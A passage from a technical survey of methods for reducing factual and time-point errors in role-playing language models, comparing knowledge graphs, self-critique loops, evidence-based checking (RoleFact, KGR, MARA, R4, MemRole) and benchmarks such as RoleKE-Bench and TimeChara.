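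Model strength has no consistent effect on how much a graph helps. In the CharacterRAG test, LightRAG raised scores by 42 points for Gemma and 50 for Qwen but lowered them by 1.6 for GPT-4.1, which suggests that weaker models gain more. In RoleRAG's tests on Harry Potter, however, smaller models made less use of the facts they received. In Sui and colleagues' tests, paths from the graph raised precision by 20.3 points for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B alike. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

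The model that builds the graph also affects the results. When Han and colleagues built the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on the news questions rose from 71.2% to 75.1% with Llama 3.1 70B writing the answers, but didn't improve with the 8B version (69.0% and 68.7%). The GPT-4o graph also made both models worse at recognising questions that the articles couldn't answer. The 70B model's score on those fell from 88.7% to 81.1%, compared with 91.4% for text retrieval. For a character who should often say "I don't know", that loss could cancel out the gain.

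A developer can use both a graph and plain text. Llama 3.1 8B answered 13.6% of the news questions correctly only with GraphRAG and another 11.6% correctly only with text retrieval. With the 70B model, putting the results of both methods in the prompt improved on the better single method by 6.4%, while having a model pick one method for each question improved on it by 1.1%.

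## Having the model critique its own draft

A model can receive the right facts and still contradict them, as happened repeatedly in tests of RoleRAG. With self-reflection, the model tries to catch such errors after writing its answer. This takes only a few extra prompts, so it is much easier to set up than a knowledge graph. Whether it reduces errors depends on how well a model judges its own work, a question researchers have disputed since 2023.

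### The loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its usual form. One model does every step, with a different prompt for each:

1. Draft: the model answers the question.
2. Critique: the model reads the question and the draft, and lists faults.
3. Rewrite: the model reads all the drafts and critiques so far and writes a new version.
4. Stop: the program ends the loop after a set number of rounds (at most four in their tests) or when the critique signals that the answer is good enough.

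The critique has to point to particular words and propose a concrete change. When ChatGPT had to rewrite passages with the opposite sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 without any critique. The first round usually helps most. On a task that required sentences containing up to 30 given concepts, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

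For a character, the critique also needs criteria. A prompt for Harry just after his first Christmas at Hogwarts might look like this in outline:

- Task: check this reply without rewriting it. The character is Harry Potter, in the Christmas holidays of his first year.
- Checks: list every claim about the story. Has it happened yet? Did Harry see it or hear about it? Does the reply accept a false premise in the question?
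- Report: for each fault, quote the words, name the kind of error and say what should change.
- No faults: return an empty list.

*MemRole* uses a prompt with a similar structure. The critic names the criterion that a reply breaks, the severity and the specific failure, or returns an empty list if nothing significant is wrong. *MemRole* uses the critiques to train a role-playing model, not to repair replies during a conversation. The critic sees a reference answer but must not quote it, so that the model in training can't copy the wording. For example, the critic may tell Harry to base a short denial on a particular memory, but may not supply his line about the Goblet of Fire.

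Self-Refine's results varied greatly by task. In ordinary dialogue, GPT-4's refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. On school maths problems, refinement raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's critique of its maths answers was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter of those answers were wrong.

Character hallucination is closer to the maths problems, because what matters is whether a statement is correct. The dialogue comparisons measured which replies people liked better, and people could prefer a livelier story about Hagrid riding a dragon even if it was just as false.

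### Noticing, knowing and rewriting

Correcting a draft takes three separate abilities. Suppose a user asks Beethoven about his violin lessons and the draft names Karl Amenda as his teacher. The model has to notice the error, know that a relative, Franz Rovantini, taught him, and rewrite the reply without adding a new error, such as an invented anecdote about Rovantini.

If a draft leaks a fact the character shouldn't know, the model can easily work out the right answer, which is for the character to profess ignorance. The model may have no way to know the right answer when the draft contains an invented detail. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey of methods that use written feedback, concludes that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model lacks.

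In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured separately how often models noticed and corrected their own errors on maths problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong answers but corrected only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, presumably because reworking a problem sometimes gives a different answer. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, corrected only 5 of its 30 errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, but this is still a guess because it rests on 30 errors from one strong model.

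Li also gave each model its own diagnosis of where the error was. This lowered the correction rate to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. According to the paper, these hints hurt all three models, but in its own figures DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

Bad critiques also caused most of the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined by hand in maths and programming. In 33% of these failures, the model located the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed the wrong fix. In the other 6%, it critiqued the draft correctly but revised it badly. Rewriting may be harder in role-play, where the new version also has to keep the character's voice.

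### How a second look can raise the error rate

A critique can also damage a good draft. A simple calculation shows when the damage outweighs the repairs. Let

- p be the share of drafts that are wrong,
- d the share of wrong drafts that the model notices,
- r the share of those that it repairs,
- f the share of good drafts that it wrongly flags, and
- h the share of those that the rewrite spoils.

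The error rate after one round is then

p(1 − d·r) + (1 − p)·f·h

The first part counts wrong drafts that stay wrong, and the second counts good drafts that become wrong. With values invented for illustration (d = 0.4, r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and h = 0.5), an error rate of 30% falls to 25.1%, but an error rate of 10% rises to 11.7%. The same critic can therefore help a weak model and harm a good one, because fewer of the good model's drafts need fixing and more of them can be spoiled.

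The two effects cancel out when p = f·h ÷ (d·r + f·h), which is about 15% here. If the four rates stayed the same from round to round, repeating the loop would push any starting error rate towards that figure:

| Rounds | Starting at 30% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 25.1% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 14.1% |

The rates would change in practice, since the model would probably fix the easy errors first. Still, the calculation gives developers reason to lower f by telling the critic that the draft may be fine, and to reserve the critique for questions that often go wrong, such as those about minor characters or the future.

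### Noticing errors about a character

The most direct evidence on whether models notice errors comes from RoleKE-Bench, a test by Zhang and colleagues in which every question contains a planted error. The table shows the share of errors each model caught while playing a character, for some of the 21 models tested.

| Model | Error the character could correct | Error beyond the character's knowledge |
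|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.1% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.0% | 58.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8% | 25.3% |
| CharacterGLM | 17.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 14.8% | 30.2% |

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two reasoning models here, are recalculated from their scores on four kinds of memory because the printed averages can't be right. The paper gives DeepSeek-R1 an average of 60.4% on correctable errors, but its highest score on any of the four is 57.5%.

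Among the errors a character could correct, small changes to events were especially hard to catch. GPT-4o caught 39.3% of these, compared with 58.9% of errors about who the character is. CharacterGLM, a model built for role-play, did worse than most general-purpose models.

The marking was strict about errors beyond the character's knowledge. One question asks Martin Luther King Jr. whether he is the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. A reply that only denies it fails, because King should be baffled by the name and by the idea of a programming language. Some replies therefore failed because the model noticed the error but didn't act ignorant enough. The planted errors are also in the user's questions, so the test shows only indirectly how well a model would spot errors in its own drafts.

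Zhang and colleagues then tried several remedies on three of the weaker models. In their version of self-reflection, the model saw its first reply and an instruction to rethink and answer again. The prompt gave no criteria for the critique. Their own method, Self-Recollection and Self-Doubt, works before the final answer:

1. The model writes a short account of who the character is.
2. It states three true memories related to the question, without answering it.
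3. A program uses those memories to search the character's Wikipedia material.
4. The model reads the results and voices the character's doubts about the question, which the prompt says came from "a malicious person".
5. It answers with all of this in the prompt, along with worked examples of good replies.

Searching with the character's memories keeps a user's false claim out of the search. When a user asked Llama 3 8B, playing Beethoven, about his lessons with Amenda, it described them as real. With ordinary text retrieval, it named another wrong teacher, Ignaz Schuppanzigh. With the full method, its answer questioned the claim and named Rovantini.

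| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing prompt only | 24.5% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Self-reflection | 25.1% | 43.0% | 22.9% |
| Text retrieval | 37.8% | 57.8% | 43.5% |
| Worked examples | 43.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% |
| Retrieval and examples | 73.1% | 71.0% | 55.3% |
| Recollection and doubt | 80.1% | 78.1% | 72.0% |

Plain self-reflection raised the average by about half a point. With Llama 3 8B, it caught 7.6 points more of the correctable errors but 6.7 points fewer of those beyond the character's knowledge, and these opposite changes largely cancel out in the average.

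The full method gained 35 to 56 points, but most of that came from retrieval and examples, which together added 28 to 49. Recollection and doubt added about 7 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama and 17 for Qwen. In a smaller test with questions for Beethoven and Julius Caesar, the method raised GPT-4o's average from 58.2% to 91.8%, which suggests that it also works on a stronger model.

These scores don't measure the rate of false alarms, because every question in the test contains an error. A model that treated every question as wrong would do well. A prompt that attributes the question to a malicious person seems likely to encourage this behavior, which could introduce new errors, such as a model playing Beethoven doubting that he wrote the *Moonlight Sonata*. In the calculation above, the test gives some idea of d and r but none of f and h.

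### Whether models can correct themselves unaided

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) started the dispute with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They pointed out that some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Without that help, accuracy fell or failed to rise in every test. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% on school maths after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions, where the wrong options looked plausible and asking the model to review its answer seemed to push it to switch.

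The wording of the critique prompt mattered too. Llama 2 scored 62.0% on maths with no critique, and between 43.5% and 58.0% after one round, depending on the prompt.

A critique prompt often contains instructions that the first prompt lacked. Huang and colleagues reran Self-Refine's task of including many concepts in a sentence, where critique and revision had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without any critique, and critique and revision then lowered the score to 75.1. A role-play developer should therefore put the time point and the rules about what the character can know in the first prompt before crediting any gain to self-reflection.

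The other objection is that a loop uses several answers, so a fair comparison gives the alternative just as many. Huang and colleagues tested a related method in which copies of a model criticise each other. It reached 83.0% on maths with nine responses, while a simple majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. (Madaan and colleagues did make one such comparison for Self-Refine, and people preferred its output to all four of ChatGPT's unrefined attempts.)

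Later work is more favourable. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models without outside feedback and found that, pooled across models, a second pass improved results on every benchmark. They counted how often the second pass repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones, so d·r and f·h can be calculated.

| Task and model | Wrong drafts repaired (d·r) | Right drafts spoiled (f·h) | Accuracy before and after |
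|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 38% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 27% | 23% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Expert exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 27% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The second pass did almost no harm with any model on the logic formulas, which are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones than of its wrong answers to right ones. Its accuracy still rose slightly because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. Across about 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle, the gain from the second pass tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

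In role-play, a critique should therefore catch leaks about a character's future more easily than invented memories, although Stav and colleagues didn't test open-ended writing. When they tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a word game with no clearly right answer, it changed its clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, already review their own work. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight of them on maths. Over 90% of the reviews left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The reviews made up 17% to 48% of the generated text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Corrections were rare partly because many first answers were already right, so the 2% isn't the share of wrong answers that the reviews fixed. But *Superficial Reflection or Genuine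 Thought?* (2025) also found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly repeated their earlier reasoning when they checked an answer.

Sometimes a model can recognise an error but doesn't do so in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

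Across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so a model that corrected 80% of a user's errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. However, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that open-weight models often corrected errors planted in their reasoning without any such prompt.

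For role-play, this suggests presenting the draft to the critic as somebody else's work, though the benefit may be small. When Tsui presented errors that models had made naturally as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Natural errors may come from something the model never learned, whereas it often knows how to fix planted ones.

### False diagnoses kept in memory

Some systems save their critiques and read them again on later attempts. In Reflexion (2023), an agent that fails a task writes down what went wrong and adds the note to its next prompt. If the note is wrong, it can carry the error into later attempts. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models and found that a model's explanation of its own error may not match its accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the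 diagnosis is right.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined records of Reflexion agents running on GPT-3.5 in simulated household tasks. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, 16 had "frozen" memories, in which at least half of the later notes nearly duplicated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to use. One task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent saw the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

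To see whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, wiping the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on its first try that had taken seven and eight attempts with notes. It still did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so bad notes were not the only problem.

They then replaced the agent's own diagnosis with evidence from a program, which picked out actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" or that the agent kept repeating, and added them to the prompt for the next note. The share of notes naming the right object rose from zero to 86%, and repetition fell sharply, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in every note without this help and still solved only two tasks. It sometimes copied numbered plans from its notes into its actions, and the simulator couldn't carry them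 out.

These tasks had a clear success or failure, unlike conversations with characters. Dixit and colleagues blame feedback that reports a failure without identifying the step that caused it. A role-playing model often gets even less feedback, because a user may not notice an invented memory or may enjoy it. If a critique wrongly recorded that Hermione had watched Harry unwrap the Invisibility Cloak, the model could repeat the error in every later conversation.

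*Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (2026) describes a role-playing system that can edit the character's configuration and its own procedure for diagnosing and repairing failures. The system keeps these two kinds of edit separate and explicitly protects behaviour specific to the character. A simpler precaution is to discard each critique once the model has rewritten the reply, so that a false diagnosis affects only that reply.

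## Checking the draft against outside evidence

A model that reviews its draft from memory can't detect that Karl Amenda is the wrong name for Beethoven's violin teacher if it never learned the right one. If the prompt includes a biography, the model only has to compare its draft with that text, which also gives the correct name, Franz Rovantini.

Evidence also seems to help models that judge other models' replies. In *R4*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent three automatic judges were with human judgement on replies by six characters from *Harry Potter* and the Chinese fantasy series *Dragon Raja*. Background on the character raised the consistency score of a small reasoning model from 0.40 to 0.59, and that of a judge trained on role-play from 0.70 to 0.79.

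### RoleFact

The clearest early design for characters is RoleFact, which Sadeq and colleagues published in 2024. It works in five steps:

1. A program uses the user's question to search the script for relevant passages. The model drafts a reply from these and a character profile.
2. The model splits the draft into single statements and replaces words like "I" and "he" with names, so that each statement makes sense by itself.
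3. The model compares each statement with the retrieved passages and keeps those they support.
4. For each remaining statement, the model says from memory whether the story supports it. It does this m times. If it says yes k times, the statement stays when k ÷ m is at least a threshold t.
5. The model rewrites the reply without the statements that failed. It may also correct a false premise in the question.

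The fourth step is needed because a search returns only a few passages, which leave out many true statements. The threshold controls how much of the model's knowledge from training stays in the draft.

Suppose a user asks Harry, just after the Sorting, about his journey to Hogwarts and what he thinks of Professor Snape. The draft reads: "I shared a compartment with Ron. Hagrid had to tell me I was a wizard! Neville lost his toad on the train, and Professor Snape helped him look for it. Snape's secretly protecting me, you know." The search found only the passage about Ron. The votes below are invented for illustration and use m = 10.

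| Statement | In the passages? | Yes votes | t = 0.3 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry shared a compartment with Ron | Yes | Not needed | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Hagrid told Harry he was a wizard | No | 10 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Neville lost his toad on the train | No | 5 | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| Snape helped look for the toad | No | 1 | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Snape is secretly protecting Harry | No | 7 | Keep | Keep | Delete |

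All three thresholds remove the invented search for the toad. The low threshold keeps every true detail, but it also keeps a fact Harry learns only later. The high threshold removes that fact, but it also removes the true mention of Neville's toad and everything about Snape, so the reply leaves half the question unanswered. The middle threshold does worst here because it removes the mention of Neville's toad but still includes the fact Harry shouldn't know yet.

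Sadeq and colleagues chose t = 0.6 after trying different values on 1,000 questions of each type. That value gave the best factual precision on questions without a time limit. Lower thresholds increased both the informativeness of answers and the number of leaks about the future, and higher thresholds reduced both.

The votes measure the model's confidence that something happens in the story, not whether the character knows it yet. The prompt for the fourth step names the character and the story but not the time point. If Snape's secret got all ten votes, as a famous plot twist might, no threshold would remove it. The only solutions would be to skip the memory check or add the time point to its prompt.

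### What RoleFact gained and lost

To test the method, Sadeq and colleagues built a dataset of more than 2,000 characters from 1,152 storylines in film scripts and Shakespeare's plays. Its 72,000 interviews are divided equally among four tasks. One task consists of 18,000 adversarial questions that involve other fictional worlds, such as asking Anakin Skywalker from *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock from *Star Trek*. Another consists of open-ended questions about the character's own story. In the last two tasks, continuing a dialogue and answering questions about a scene, the character may know only what has happened so far.

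RoleFact was compared with three other methods. The baseline used a profile and retrieved dialogue but didn't check its draft. Strict rewriting removed everything the retrieved text didn't support, and self-reflection relied on the model's own confidence. The table gives GPT-3.5's factual precision, followed by the number of supported statements per reply.

| Task | Baseline | Strict rewriting | Self-reflection | RoleFact |
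|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions | 0.61 / 3.7 | 0.65 / 2.8 | 0.63 / 3.1 | 0.72 / 3.7 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.76 / 5.8 | 0.79 / 5.6 | 0.78 / 5.7 | 0.88 / 5.8 |
| Continuing a dialogue | 0.65 / 4.2 | 0.68 / 3.8 | 0.66 / 3.9 | 0.77 / 4.0 |
| Questions about a scene | 0.74 / 4.8 | 0.77 / 4.3 | 0.75 / 4.3 | 0.85 / 4.6 |

The paper reports an 18% relative improvement over the baseline on adversarial questions, which is a rise of 11 points. For characters outside the ten most popular in each story, the relative improvement was 23%.

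Dividing the number of supported statements by precision gives the total number of statements, which shows roughly what each method removed. On adversarial questions, the baseline made about 6.1 statements per reply, of which 2.4 were unsupported. Strict rewriting removed about 0.9 unsupported statements and as many supported ones. RoleFact also removed about 0.9 unsupported statements but kept the supported ones. On the two tasks with a time limit, it lost about 0.2 supported statements per reply.

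The 44% cut in temporal hallucination, meaning statements that reveal the character's future, is also a relative figure. Sadeq and colleagues counted these statements by hand in a sample of 500 replies. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about a scene, the number per 100 replies fell from 26.5 to 14.7. In continued dialogues it fell from 57.2 to 38.5, so such statements were still common. Llama 3 8B improved by a similar proportion, but the smaller Vicuna 7B improved by only about 15% on scenes and 13% on dialogues.

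Removing retrieval lowered RoleFact's precision on adversarial questions from 0.72 to 0.58, below the 0.61 of the baseline that used retrieved text without checking. Access to the script therefore mattered more than the checking procedure. But precision sometimes fell when the search returned more than five passages.

People rated 200 replies on a seven-point scale. For factuality, they gave RoleFact 6.1, strict rewriting 6.0 and the baseline 4.9. They found strict rewriting less informative, giving it 5.2, while RoleFact got 5.7 and the baseline 5.8.

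Strict rewriting should leave almost no unsupported statements, so its precision of only 0.65 on adversarial questions is surprising. The check may have passed unsupported statements, the rewrite may have added new ones, or the scoring may have rejected harmless remarks. The paper doesn't separate these possible causes.

In one published example, RoleFact keeps a statement it should have removed. A user asks Tony Stark how he built a Kryptonite suit to fight Superman, and Stark answers that Kryptonite "is from the DC Universe, not Marvel". This is true, but a Marvel character could not know it. Self-reflection and strict rewriting both handle this question better, producing a Stark who denies any involvement with Kryptonite.

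### Looking up what the draft claims

RoleFact searches the script with the user's question, then checks every statement in the draft against the same few passages. If the draft brings up something the question didn't mention, those passages may not cover it. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-Based Retrofitting* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents KGR, a method that instead looks up the draft's own claims in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph about the real world.

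They give the example of a user who asks when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. The draft says that his father was Nicolas Chopin, born on June 17, 1771. KGR then proceeds as follows:

1. The model splits the draft into two claims, one about who the father was and one about his birthday.
2. It picks out the people and things in those claims, and a program fetches the facts around them from the graph.
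3. The model selects the relevant facts, including a triple that gives Nicolas Chopin's date of birth as April 15, 1771.
4. It compares each claim with the selected facts and suggests a correction for the birthday.
5. It rewrites the draft, and the process can start again.

A search based on the question would begin with Frédéric, because the question doesn't name Nicolas. Repeating the process helps when one error hides another. When ChatGPT was asked which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died, it placed his death in Moscow. The first round corrected this to Rome but left Rome as the capital of a Russian district. The second round corrected the region to Lazio.

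To isolate the benefit of checking the draft, Guan and colleagues compared KGR with a version that used the same methods to identify entities and select facts but looked up facts about the question instead. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Question set | ChatGPT, question lookup | ChatGPT, KGR | text-davinci-003, question lookup | text-davinci-003, KGR |
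|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Questions | 54.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Mintaka | 48.0 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.0 | 32.7 | 22.0 | 34.0 |

Looking up the draft's claims did better in five of the six comparisons, with the largest gain on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But each set had only 50 questions, so a four-point lead means two more correct answers. On Mintaka, ChatGPT also got 53.1% by reasoning step by step without a graph.

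Most of KGR's failures came from picking the wrong entities or facts. The model sometimes looked up common words such as "films" or "apple", which filled the prompt with useless triples. Fetching more triples made it more likely to find the right one, but also brought in much more irrelevant material.

Guan and colleagues tested KGR only on questions about the real world, so its value for characters is still a guess. (The RoleFact paper uses the same initials for strict rewriting, which doesn't use a graph.) Graph-based KGR is suited to catching one common error. Suppose a user asks Hermione how she spent her first Christmas holidays, and the draft has her watching Harry unwrap the Invisibility Cloak. The Cloak appears in the draft but not in the question, so a lookup based on the draft could find the edge that records her absence.

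The same lookup would approve first-year Harry's marriage to Ginny, though, unless it covered only what he knows at that time point.

ReverieMem, the system that lists who knows each fact, searches beyond the user's question before it writes a reply. In the version Tang and colleagues describe, the model uses the character's recalled scenes to generate one concrete question about a name, object, place or event. The program looks up the answer, and any further question has to take a new angle. This search can find facts the user didn't mention, but it can't catch an error that first appears in the finished reply.

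### Separate critics for facts and persona

*Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues, 2025) describes MARA, a system that splits the work of a single critique among three critics. One revises facts, one revises persona and one revises coherence with the earlier conversation. A planner reads the question and the draft, then decides which critics to use and in what order. Each critic works on the version left by the one before.

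MARA's fact critic judges accuracy from the model's own knowledge rather than a source text, so MARA doesn't fully combine the two remedies. Jeong and colleagues leave retrieval for future work. In their paper, "persona" means the user's profile, such as a liking for lakes, rather than a character's personality.

The evaluation measured how accurately replies used the relevant fact, from 0 to 1, in conversations that needed both facts and personalisation. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the drafts, and the fact critic ran on the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

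| Version | Factual grounding |
|---|---|
| Draft without revision | 0.49 |
| Persona critic only | 0.49 |
| Coherence critic only | 0.53 |
| Fact critic only | 0.61 |
| One critic for all three tasks | 0.58 |
| The same critic, repeated | 0.50 |
| MARA | 0.65 |

The fact critic accounts for most of the gain. Repeating the single critic removed nearly all of its benefit, which fits the earlier finding that further rounds can make good drafts worse. When the fact critic used the same model that wrote the drafts, MARA's score fell to 0.57, so about half of the improvement depended on a stronger critic.

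In a separate role-playing test, MARA raised grounding only from 0.41 to 0.44, the same score as ordinary Self-Refine. MARA's replies were clearly more engaging, scoring 2.52 out of 3 compared with 2.04 for Self-Refine. Compared with a single self-critique, splitting up the critique apparently made conversations livelier but no more factual. The natural next step would be to add character-specific retrieval to the fact critic, which Jeong and colleagues didn't test.

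### Using evidence to train the character

Checking every reply takes extra steps during the conversation. A developer can instead use the evidence in training, so the model learns to write better first drafts.

R4 checks replies against outside evidence using a judge that can reason and search. GPT-4o first divides novels into scenes and records their events, each character's perspective and selected dialogue. The judge reads two replies, searches this material and picks the better one. After training, it agreed with human preferences on 87% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The role-playing model is then trained by having it write several replies to each question and rewarding those that win the most comparisons. This model can also search the material while it writes.

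Experiments with parts of the system removed show how much each search contributes. The score, out of 100, is an average of five ratings for knowledge and personality.

| Version | Character consistency |
|---|---|
| Full R4 | 64.6 |
| Judge can't search | 58.3 |
| Role-playing model can't search | 55.5 |
| Neither can search | 51.7 |
| Both search general rather than character-specific material | 48.0 |
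| Neither reasons | 48.2 |

Retrieval helped both the judge and the role-playing model, but searching unfocused material was worse than not searching at all. Reasoning mattered especially for the judge. The score fell to 49.9 when the judge couldn't reason, compared with 56.9 when only the role-playing model couldn't.

R4 improved much more at behaving like the character than at avoiding hallucination. It scored 68.0 for behaving like the character, compared with 44.0 for the untrained Qwen2.5 32B, which had the same search material. For avoiding hallucination, R4 scored 62.2 and the untrained model scored 58.8. The ablation results don't list hallucination separately, so they can't show how much retrieval contributed to that small gain.

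A reference answer can serve as the evidence too. The scoring prompt in *MOA* (2025), a training method for role-playing models, uses one to find the knowledge boundary. If the reference answers the question, the character should know the answer; otherwise, the character should refuse. A reply that refuses when it should answer, or answers when it should refuse, scores zero. This rule is simple, but a character who dodges the question out of embarrassment in the reference would look as if they didn't know the answer.

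*MemRole*, published in November 2026, turns the reference into written advice. Each character has a pool of memories from earlier scenes in which they were physically present. Training first teaches the model to choose relevant memories and plan a response, then continues as follows:

1. The model writes a reply and the reasoning behind it.
2. A frozen copy compares them with the reference and writes a critique. It follows a checklist of weaknesses that the researchers collected from the model's earlier attempts.
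3. The frozen copy reads the critique and works out how likely each next word of the reply should be.
4. Training moves the model's own predictions, made without the critique, closer to those of the frozen copy.

The model's input never includes the critique, so training has to teach the model to write as if it did. The table shows the 8B version's results with different kinds of training.

| Training | Dialogue | Use of memories |
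|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Then guidance from a copy that sees the full reference | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| Then guidance from a copy that sees a critique, without the checklist | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Then guidance from a copy that sees a critique, with the checklist | 51.7 | 54.8 |

Critiques with the checklist raised the dialogue score by 4.9 points and the memory score by 7.6 compared with imitation alone. They also worked better than showing the frozen copy the whole reference, perhaps because a critique points to the specific fault. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, so some could depend on the judge. In a separate experiment, removing the step in which the model chooses memories lowered the memory score by 10.1 points, more than removing the critique stage did.

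The larger MemRole-32B averaged 64.3, compared with 49.1 for the Qwen3 model it started from and 64.5 for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 was about eight points ahead. The scores cover storyline, character and use of memory, but they don't directly measure invented facts. The critiques stop after training, so nothing would catch an error that training failed to prevent.

### When the evidence is missing or wrong

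Checking a draft against incomplete or incorrect evidence can remove true statements and keep false ones. Suppose a draft has ten statements, seven true and three false. The evidence supports five of the true ones and, because of an error in the graph, one of the false ones. A strict rewrite, which keeps only supported statements, leaves six, five of them true. Precision rises from 70% to 83%, but the reply has lost two true details and kept a false one that now looks verified. A judge that used the same evidence would score the reply at 100%, because the evidence supports all six statements.

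The R4 paper contains a real case, although Wang and colleagues present it as a success. A user asks Lu Mingfei, the hero of *Dragon Raja*, why he went on a dangerous mission when he was afraid of dying. The model's initial plan is to answer that others pushed him into it. A search then returns results that describe Chen Motong as his brother and mention her death. The model rejects this plan as wrong, and Lu Mingfei explains that he went because of "my brother, Chen Motong", who was "already gone".

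Chen Motong is the full name of Nono, the young woman he loves, and she is alive in a later book. In the paper's other example, the same system correctly retrieves that he secretly likes Nono. Alias merging might have exposed the contradiction by putting both descriptions on one node. Without merging, reflection made the answer worse, because the model favored the retrieved text over what it had first generated.

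R4's judge and role-playing model also share their search material. If an entry is wrong, the character can repeat the error and the judge can reward it for doing so. The same weakness arises when one graph both supplies facts for the draft and is used to check it. If the graph has merged the two Tom Riddles, the character may describe Voldemort as a rich Muggle, and the graph will support the claim. Checking the draft against the original passages could reveal the error.

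RoleFact checks only whether the retrieved passages support a statement, so it treats statements they contradict the same way as statements they don't mention. A developer could have the model delete contradicted statements immediately and have the program run a new search for each unmentioned one, using the statement itself as the query. For Neville's toad, that search would probably find the scene on the train, and Harry could keep the detail.

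## Retrieval and self-correction tested on the same questions

Studies of retrieval and studies of self-correction mostly use different characters, questions and scores, so their gains are hard to compare. RoleKE-Bench tested both methods on the same questions, but all of those questions contain a planted error. Ahn and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2024 with TimeChara, their benchmark for characters who speak from a particular moment in a story. Because they scored each kind of question separately, their results still show which mistakes each method fixes, although the models they tested are now outdated.

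### Five questions about one cloak

TimeChara has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The characters appear at 219 time points in total, such as Hermione at Christmas in her first year. Ahn and colleagues chose these series partly because models have memorized them well and could therefore reveal many details that a character shouldn't know.

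One scene can produce several kinds of question, depending on who answers and when. The table uses the Christmas scene in which Harry unwraps the Invisibility Cloak. The question to Hermione and Ron comes from the benchmark, and the others follow its rules.

| Type | Who answers | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Harry, at Halloween before that Christmas | How did you feel when you received the Cloak? | He has no idea what the interviewer means |
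| Absent | Hermione, that Christmas | Did you see the moment when Harry received it? | No |
| Present | Ron, that Christmas | Did you see the moment when Harry received it? | Yes |
| Past fact | Harry, a year later | Who owned the Cloak before you? | His father |
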